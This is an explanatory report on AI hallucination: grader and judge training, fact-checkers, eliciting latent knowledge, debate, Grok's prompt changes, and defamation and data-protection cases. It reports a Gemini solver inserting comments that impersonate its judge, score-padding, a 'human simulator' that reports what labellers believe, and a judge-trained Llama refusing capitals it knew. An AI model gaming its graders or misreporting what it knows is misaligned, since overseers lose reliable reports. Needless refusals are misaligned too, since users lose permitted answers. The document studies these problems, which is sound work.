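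Hardly any of the grader's knowledge about individual answers carried over to new questions. Even training with the correct answers fixed only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training with a grader that knew nothing. A grader's mistakes about individual answers didn't carry over either. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted about 84% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only about 35% of its wrong answers to new ones. The model had memorised which wrong answers earned a reward, but those answers had no general pattern that it could apply to new questions.

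The judge's doubts about a whole category of questions did carry over to the model. Llama 3.1 8B could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Roman Empire, before Yue and Vance trained it with a judge strict enough to make it abstain when unsure. The training questions included twelve other former capitals that Llama already got right, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 capitals, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked that reply, Llama gave the right answer to 94% of the questions it had refused. Using a majority vote of five judge models caused nearly the same loss, because the judges shared these doubts.

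Accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the problem, because the model abstained less on other subjects. A developer would have to test each category separately, including those nobody thought to worry about.

Yue and Vance also found a way to train abstention without a judge. They rewarded each model for giving the answer that most of its earlier attempts agreed on, and for abstaining when they disagreed. On new questions, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers, and the models kept about nine in ten of the former capitals. So developers don't need to know the truth to discourage many guesses. But if a model has consistently given the same false answer, this method will reward it for repeating it.

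### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Most automatic fact-checkers for longer answers split the text into claims and check each one against documents, as Meta's researchers did in training. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, checked claims against Wikipedia. SAFE, from 2024, searches the web instead, so it can check claims on more subjects.

Jerry Wei and colleagues, who built SAFE, reported that it agreed with paid human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. They rechecked 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was correct about 93% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because people and programs can make the same mistake. In Yue and Vance's study, human annotators agreed with a Claude model's verdicts on short answers 93% of the time.

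Splitting the answer into claims is the more reliable part. Two of the researchers behind *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. The model had missed only three claims and misrepresented the original answer in one. Another 13 of the extracted claims made no sense without the surrounding text. A claim like "He resigned in 1998" can't be checked without knowing who "he" is.

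But the score also depends on how finely a program divides the text, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 80%. If another program splits each true claim in two, the same answer has 16 true claims and two false ones and scores 89%. Meta's researchers found that when developers use the score as a reward, models learn to add true but irrelevant statements. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tested a reward with a term for relevance, but the term was too weak to stop this padding.

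Recent versions are mainly faster. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriFastScore, which collects evidence with a search, then uses a small trained model to extract and judge all the claims in roughly one step. Another program, FaStFact, skips the search for claims it can already judge with confidence, and reads larger parts of each document when it does search. Skipping searches is risky because a checker can be confidently wrong about the same claims as the model it is checking.

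### When the model knows more than its judges

All of these checks require evidence that is available and that the judge can understand. The problem is harder when a model has information that its judges lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Under one plan, a thief replaces the diamond with a fake that looks the same on camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must have represented the swap internally, but the people watching cannot see it.

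A developer could train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using labels from people in cases they understand, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases they don't. The system could learn to answer in two ways. A "direct translator" reports what the system itself has represented about the diamond. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers whenever the labellers are right, so training on those cases doesn't favor the translator. When the labellers are wrong, the simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

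Friedl and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2026. In their more ordinary example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct by training on an engineer's labels. If the engineer's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, a model that is fully capable at the training task will predict the engineer's verdicts instead of reporting its own best judgement. Even if every label is correct, training may still produce a model that predicts the engineer's verdicts, and it will give wrong answers about bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

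The theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is narrower than the title suggests, covering only training that depends solely on a model's behaviour and doesn't favour one capable model over another. Such training can't guarantee honesty but might still produce it, and the theorem doesn't establish how often. Methods that also use a model's internal activations fall outside the theorem, but truth probes have so far done badly on kinds of falsehood they weren't trained on.

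*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good each evaluator is, then asking it to answer as if an ideal one were judging it. This might teach a model that better evaluators reward truer answers. But no training example can come from an ideal evaluator, so the developer has to hope the model extends the pattern correctly.

Current models may not be withholding much information, at least in ordinary use. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a way to test this by asking a model for a probability and separately having it choose an action. If the choice predicts the truth better than the stated probability does, the model has information that its stated probability leaves out. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many responses. For the best models, a single stated probability captured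 over 90% of what the inferred belief could predict about their other responses, though much less for weaker models. These results are encouraging, but they don't cover a model trained with rewards for saying what its judges would believe.

### Debate between models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using one AI system to expose another's mistakes. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped the judge wouldn't have to solve the whole problem. If a proof has 500 steps and one is wrong, the opponent can point to that step, and the judge only has to check it.

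A theorem supports this idea. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), if both sides argue perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes problems that would take an enormous amount of time to solve directly. The theorem doesn't show that debate will work in practice, because real systems don't argue perfectly and real judges can fall for a bad argument.

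*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate during training at Google DeepMind. A Gemini model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether its final answers were right. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded the solver for matching them.

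Without an opponent, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it was inserting comments that impersonated the judge in almost every answer. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write short critiques of its solutions, and it got a higher reward for a critique when fewer of the judge's votes went to the solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

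| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers. Avoiding the later decline in accuracy matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. But debate needed careful limits. When critiques could be any length, the critic won almost every time by writing a lot, and when the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution. The tests also covered only mathematics, where an error is usually a specific step that a critic can identify, while a false claim about an obscure person may contain no such step.

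In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Human judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. The study included 507 human judgements across five experiments. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When judges instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the false statement as often as the true one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

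Debate clearly helped, but people still chose the false statement about four times in ten, compared with five in ten by guessing. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy after a debate to 65.3%. Results varied among AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may have been due to chance.

In earlier studies, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were inconsistent when everyone had the same information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of several oversight methods. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

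Christiano and colleagues doubted that debate would solve their problem even if it worked as intended. Debate can help people learn whatever an AI system can explain to them, but training may give a model knowledge that would take far more computation to explain. In the worst case, nothing in the model's picture of the world clearly corresponds to a human idea such as "diamond", so the judge cannot connect the two.

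### Who decides what counts as true

A grader needs a standard of truth, and some questions don't have an obvious one. Kazakhstan called its capital Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022 and Astana before and after, so a grader using an answer key from 2020 would mark today's correct answer wrong. Some of Yue and Vance's models named Edirne when asked for the capital of the Ottoman Empire, and Edirne was an earlier capital. Dates and clearer questions can fix many problems of this kind, but they can't settle whether a country should admit more refugees, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about the answer.

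Evans and colleagues proposed institutions that would evaluate AI systems for truthfulness before and after release. One reason not to rely on existing law is that many human penalties for lying depend on an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish in a program. They also warned that political interests could take over the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. The danger is greater than with a single newspaper or school, because one standard could shape what a system tells hundreds of millions of people.

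In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online discussion of the proposal, one questioner asked whether it might inspire politicians and chief executives to put more pressure on AI systems to accept falsehoods. Another reader of Evans and colleagues suggested letting people choose among several evaluators with different beliefs, and worried that this would split the internet into separate propaganda systems. Competition would limit any one evaluator's power, but people would probably choose one that shared their misconceptions. The same reader suggested regulating systems designed to persuade people, which would avoid some disputes about truth but would do nothing about honest mistakes.

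Leaving the decision to companies doesn't avoid the problem, because a developer already sets a standard, perhaps without noticing, when it chooses labels, documents and judge models. If a few rejected answers can make a model refuse nearly every question about former capitals, a judge model's uncertainty about a political or religious subject might have a similar effect. Companies could make this easier to detect by publishing their grading rules and letting outsiders test models subject by subject.

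Regulators could limit their own power by penalising only "negligent falsehoods", the ones an AI system should have caught. An invented court case would clearly qualify, while a contested economic forecast usually wouldn't. A narrower standard leaves less room for political abuse but lets more falsehoods on disputed subjects go unpunished.

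## What developers can choose, and what it costs

A rule against negligent falsehoods requires a way to tell which falsehoods a developer could have avoided, and what the developer would have had to give up to avoid them. Researchers have measured much of this tradeoff for short factual questions.

### The price of fewer errors

The results below come from different models and tests, so they don't show which setting works best.

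| Change of setting | Effect on errors | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold raised from 0% to 50% in training, Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong answers fall from 63% of questions to 21% | Correct answers fall from 37% to 31% | Wei and colleagues |
| Consistency check, GPT-5 | Wrong answers fall from about 44% to 14% | Correct answers fall from 49% to 42%, and the model runs three times | Kalai and colleagues |
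| Web search, GPT-5 with reasoning | False claims in biographies fall from 3.7% to 1.0% | Search fees, delay and some unreliable pages | OpenAI |
| Largest instead of smallest GPT-5 reasoning model, no search | False claims in biographies fall from 7.8% to 3.7% | More computation for every token | OpenAI |
| High instead of medium reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon | Hallucination rate rises from 4% to 11% | More computation for every answer | Artificial Analysis |
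| Warmer tone, average of five models | Error rate rises by 7.4 points | Avoiding the rise means a less warm assistant | Ibrahim and colleagues |

We can turn the first two rows into a price. Suppose a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A change of setting is then worth making if

L × (wrong answers removed) > correct answers lost

The consistency check removed about 30 wrong answers from GPT-5's results for every 7 correct ones. Ignoring the extra computation, the check is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. That fraction is about a half for the same check on Gemini 3 Pro, about a seventh for training Llama with the higher threshold, and about an eighth for the cut in wrong answers that Google made between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. Almost everyone asking about a drug dose would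 accept these trade-offs.

As a developer removes more errors, more correct answers are lost for each error removed. When Wei and colleagues raised Llama's threshold again, from 50% to 75%, the model lost more correct answers than wrong ones. That step is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good. This is true of many medical and legal questions but probably not of trivia questions, so no single threshold will suit every use.

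Developers can limit computation more easily, since they don't have to run a consistency check on a request for a poem. Training a model to require more confidence before it answers adds almost no computation to each answer, and "I don't know" takes less computation to generate than most guesses because it is shorter.

Google's models show that the threshold can move in either direction. VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash is smart, fast, and weirdly dishonest* reports that Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of any model Artificial Analysis had tested, but that when it didn't have an answer, it made one up 91% of the time. On the search questions in Google's own FACTS suite, Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer less often than GPT-5, two Claude 4.5 models and its own predecessor, according to Mashable's *Google won’t say how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates* (2026). Less than a year later,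 Google's newest models were among the most cautious. Google may not have planned the first shift, but the technology did not force it to keep the threshold there.

### Whether users would leave

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield thinks commercial pressure rules out the obvious remedy, which is for a chatbot to decline to answer when its confidence is too low. In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, a 2025 essay for The Conversation that Live Science republished, Xing accepts the mathematics of confidence thresholds but expects people to abandon a chatbot that keeps admitting ignorance. *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, a summary of the essay, reports Xing's view that declining to answer even 30% of the time could drive users away.

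A model that weighs several possible answers and estimates its confidence costs more to run than one that guesses, because it uses more computation. Xing says that cheaper chips won't remove this difference, because they make guessing cheaper too. Xing calls the business incentives behind consumer AI "fundamentally misaligned with reducing hallucinations".

There is some evidence that people respond less favorably to systems that express uncertainty. Xing mentions an air-quality project in Salt Lake City in which people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but their own answers were more accurate. A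 company that measured only confidence in its product would have counted these phrases as a failure despite the gain in accuracy.

That experiment tested hedged answers, not refusals, and it couldn't show whether anyone would have switched to a competitor. Product releases are weak evidence on the other side. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined 52% of SimpleQA's questions in the company's own test, well above Xing's 30%. But SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, and people also ask chatbots to rewrite emails, plan meals and explain topics that every model gets right. A model that declines half of a hard quiz may decline very few everyday messages, so a moderate threshold would probably lead it to decline far fewer than 30% of all messages.

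Short-term approval also doesn't reliably predict what users will tolerate. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in a small trial before users complained about its flattery. The best evidence would come from a trial in which a company randomly assigned users to different thresholds and counted how many came back a few months later. Only the companies can run such a trial on real customers.

The argument about computation is weaker because it applies to repeated sampling and long reasoning, but not to a model that has learned in training when to decline. OpenAI adds that a model needs much less computation to be well calibrated than to be accurate. Xing accepts that the extra computation is worth paying for where mistakes are expensive, as in running critical infrastructure. The free, general-purpose chatbot is the hard case, but some of the remedies cost very little even there.

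### How companies explain the errors

OpenAI calls hallucination a fundamental challenge, but its researchers attribute much of the hallucination that remains after training to tests that reward guessing. In a 2025 preprint, they write that hallucinations "need not be mysterious" and propose that the whole industry change its main tests as a remedy.

This explanation is convenient for a company that competes on those tests. OpenAI itself sets the rewards in its training runs and decides which model to sell. Under its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, a model should express uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than give confident information that may be wrong. Yet o4-mini guessed at nearly every SimpleQA question it couldn't answer. A few months later, GPT-5-mini came much closer to following the rule, although most of the leaderboards hadn't changed.

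Google has put more emphasis on how hard the science is. A spokesperson told Mashable in May 2026 that improving factuality and managing a model's persona were "ongoing, scientific efforts", and that the whole industry still found it challenging to balance creativity with accuracy. The spokesperson also said that hallucination rates had fallen as models became more capable. In January, Dawn Bloxwich, a director of responsible development at Google DeepMind, had called hallucinations an "unintended byproduct" of creativity, according to Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026).

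Creativity and accuracy conflict in some settings, but a product can treat a request for a short story differently from a question about a benefit rate. Google's spokesperson also gave FunSearch as an example of the company's automated quality checks. FunSearch looks for solutions to mathematical and programming problems by having a model write programs, then running them to test how well they perform. This works because software can score the results, which it can't do for most claims about the world.

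Some people outside the companies also expect the errors to persist. Niranjan Krishnan, who runs AI solutions at the software company FPT, told Mashable that hallucinations can be reduced but never eliminated. Krishnan called elimination the wrong goal and said the real challenge was to build systems that say "I don't know" when appropriate. The OpenAI researchers recommend the same thing.

### Publishing error rates

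Google said that Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model that prompted Mashable's questions, was immediately available to "billions of people" through the Gemini app and the AI Mode of Google Search (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*). The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), compares the model with its predecessor on text, multilingual and image safety, the tone of its refusals and unjustified refusals. It also gives results for programming, reasoning and reading charts, but no hallucination rate or general measure of factual accuracy.

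Mashable contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish such figures. Google said it would release more about safety evaluations with the rest of the Gemini 3.5 series. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of the industry, guessed that Google's results weren't impressive, and compared error rates to nutrition labels. Klaudia Jaźwińska, of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, argued that Google owes its users more disclosure than a chatbot company does, because many people who open a search engine haven't chosen to use AI the way ChatGPT users have.

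A published accuracy figure can easily mislead. Mashable's article treats Gemini 3 Pro's 83.8% on the FACTS search questions as the highest accuracy a user can expect from Google's AI answers. Those questions are a test set, not a sample of what people type into Google, so accuracy on ordinary searches could be much higher, or lower on some subjects. A useful label would have to name the test, give the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers, and cover both the model alone and the product with its search tool.

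Developers already run tests of this kind, so the main drawback for them of publishing the results is embarrassment. Publication lets customers choose a more careful model and makes it harder for a company to trade accuracy for popularity unnoticed, though it doesn't correct any answers. Artificial Analysis can supply some of the missing figures from outside, but it can't see which questions Google's users ask.

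### When xAI changed Grok's instructions

A model's instructions are among the easiest things for a developer to change. The developer writes a system prompt, text that the software places before the user's message, and can replace it in minutes without retraining the model. In 2025, three changes to the instructions for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, altered what it told the public.

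In February, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day.

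The third episode is the most informative, because xAI tested the cause. In July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic claims. In a statement on 12 July, xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and was unrelated to the underlying language model. Its engineers removed parts of Grok's instructions and traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Those lines had led Grok to go along with extremist posts in a conversation rather than decline to respond.

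These are the company's own accounts, and people outside xAI couldn't check who made the changes or why. They still show that a few sentences from a developer can change what a model presents as fact on a chosen subject. Developers have less power to make a model more accurate. They can instruct it to ignore certain sources or tell it when to hold back, and the web-page test showed how much two sentences against guessing can help. But instructions can't supply a fact that the model lacks and can't look up.

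### A court in Munich rejects the usual defences

In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Regional Court of Munich had to decide who was responsible for a false AI Overview. When someone typed the name of a publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for a scam. The overview for that search answered "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. The system had confused two Munich publishers with other companies, and the first source it listed was a law firm's warning unrelated to either publisher.

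The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

The court granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It treated the overview as Google's own statement, because the AI had evaluated the search results and combined them in new words, and the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Under the German rule the court applied, the publishers didn't have to prove that Google was at fault.

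Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a speaker is usually still liable for a statement even if others can disprove it, and that overviews would lose much of their value if people had to check every link. People often don't check. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that people followed links from Google less often when the results included an AI summary.

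Google argued that there was nothing left to forbid because the offending text no longer appeared. But it acknowledged that it couldn't rule out the algorithms producing the text again, and the court took this as a reason to keep the order. The court also noted that Google had offered no evidence that liability would make AI in search engines impossible.

Google could probably have prevented this particular error. None of the sources connected the publishers to the other companies, and the court pointed out that Google could have compared the overview with them. By the time of the hearing, newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. No known method would let Google guarantee that a similar falsehood will never appear. But it could switch off AI Overviews for searches about these two companies, which would satisfy the order at almost no cost.

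That solution becomes expensive if thousands of companies obtain similar orders. Techdirt's Glyn Moody suggests that Google might have to withdraw AI Overviews from Germany, and that chatbot companies would be worse off because the generated answer is their whole product. Security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in the article, thinks liability could make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable. Whether that would be bad depends on how often those systems are wrong. A business may not be worth protecting if it can make money only when its customers bear the losses from its errors.

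The judgment is less demanding than these predictions suggest. The court didn't decide whether the duty to check an overview begins only after someone complains, because the publishers had complained. It also refused to forbid a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because the publishers hadn't shown that the claim was false. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the duty to investigate complaints may matter more to companies than the question of whose statement an overview is.

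Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual, and other courts may not adopt that theory. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Reuters reported on 12 June that Google would appeal (*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that summaries in any search feature sometimes miss context (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

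Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of the same product in LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company had objected to AI texts that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The court rejected the claim, partly because the search engine's operator doesn't steer the content of the text and only creates the technical conditions for it. Grünecker thinks this is closer to how AI search works in practice. But the Berlin case was about trade marks, where the legal test is whether a company used a brand in its own commercial communication, so the court didn't have to decide who is responsible for a falsehood. Both courts can be right about the facts, because Google chooses the system that writes an overview but doesn't choose the sentences.

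### Negligence in the United States

American defamation law usually requires proof that the speaker was at fault, so the difficulty of preventing errors matters much more. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's invented embezzlement case, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The court found that the journalist who received the false summary hadn't believed it, that OpenAI had warned users about errors, and that Walters hadn't shown any financial loss. It also found no negligence, because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors, and holding it liable merely for knowing that its model could be wrong would have amounted to liability without fault.

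The Georgia and Munich decisions therefore give opposite weight to a warning that AI makes mistakes. The requests also differed, since Walters wanted damages for a past statement and the publishers wanted a false statement to stop. A court can reasonably demand more proof of fault to award damages than to order a false statement stopped.

Some companies have settled instead of letting a court decide the question. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said he was at the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and Meta settled in August 2025. A settlement sets no precedent, so other developers can learn little from it about how much care the law requires.

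A negligence standard depends on technical progress. If checking against sources becomes cheap and common, a company that doesn't do it will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care. The Munich rule, however, can hold a company responsible even for an error that no known method would have prevented. No verdict in either country settles whether developers know how to make an accurate model.

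### Data protection and a wrong birthday

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, with no general exception for systems in which accuracy is hard to achieve. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it couldn't block certain information from appearing without affecting everything else ChatGPT produced about that person. The group argued that a company shouldn't use a system to produce data about people if the system can't meet the legal standard.

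OpenAI's reported reply is plausible as a description of the model, whose weights hold no separate entry for a birthday, but it is incomplete as a description of the product. ChatGPT could search for the date, or decline to give a person's birthday when it has found no document about them. Those choices would lose some correct answers, but they would not require a new scientific discovery.

In March 2025 noyb brought a more serious complaint to the Norwegian authority. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself and received a story in which he had murdered two of his sons, mixed with true details such as his home town and the number of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. Search had fixed most of the problem for people asking about Holmen,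 but it left open the legal question of whether weights that can produce a false story count as inaccurate data.

### What the US government asks of the models it buys

Governments can also influence accuracy as customers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality. The order's examples of bias come mainly from disputes over diversity policies, so the government is also taking a side on some contested subjects.

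The order directed the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, to account for technical limitations when writing the detailed rules. The office's guidance of December 2025 relies largely on vendor documents, such as model cards and acceptable use policies, along with a way for users to report bad outputs. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a maximum error rate. Under the order's wording, a model that declines half of the hardest questions should do better than one that guesses at all of them, but an agency would need the vendor's error and abstention rates to tell the two apart.
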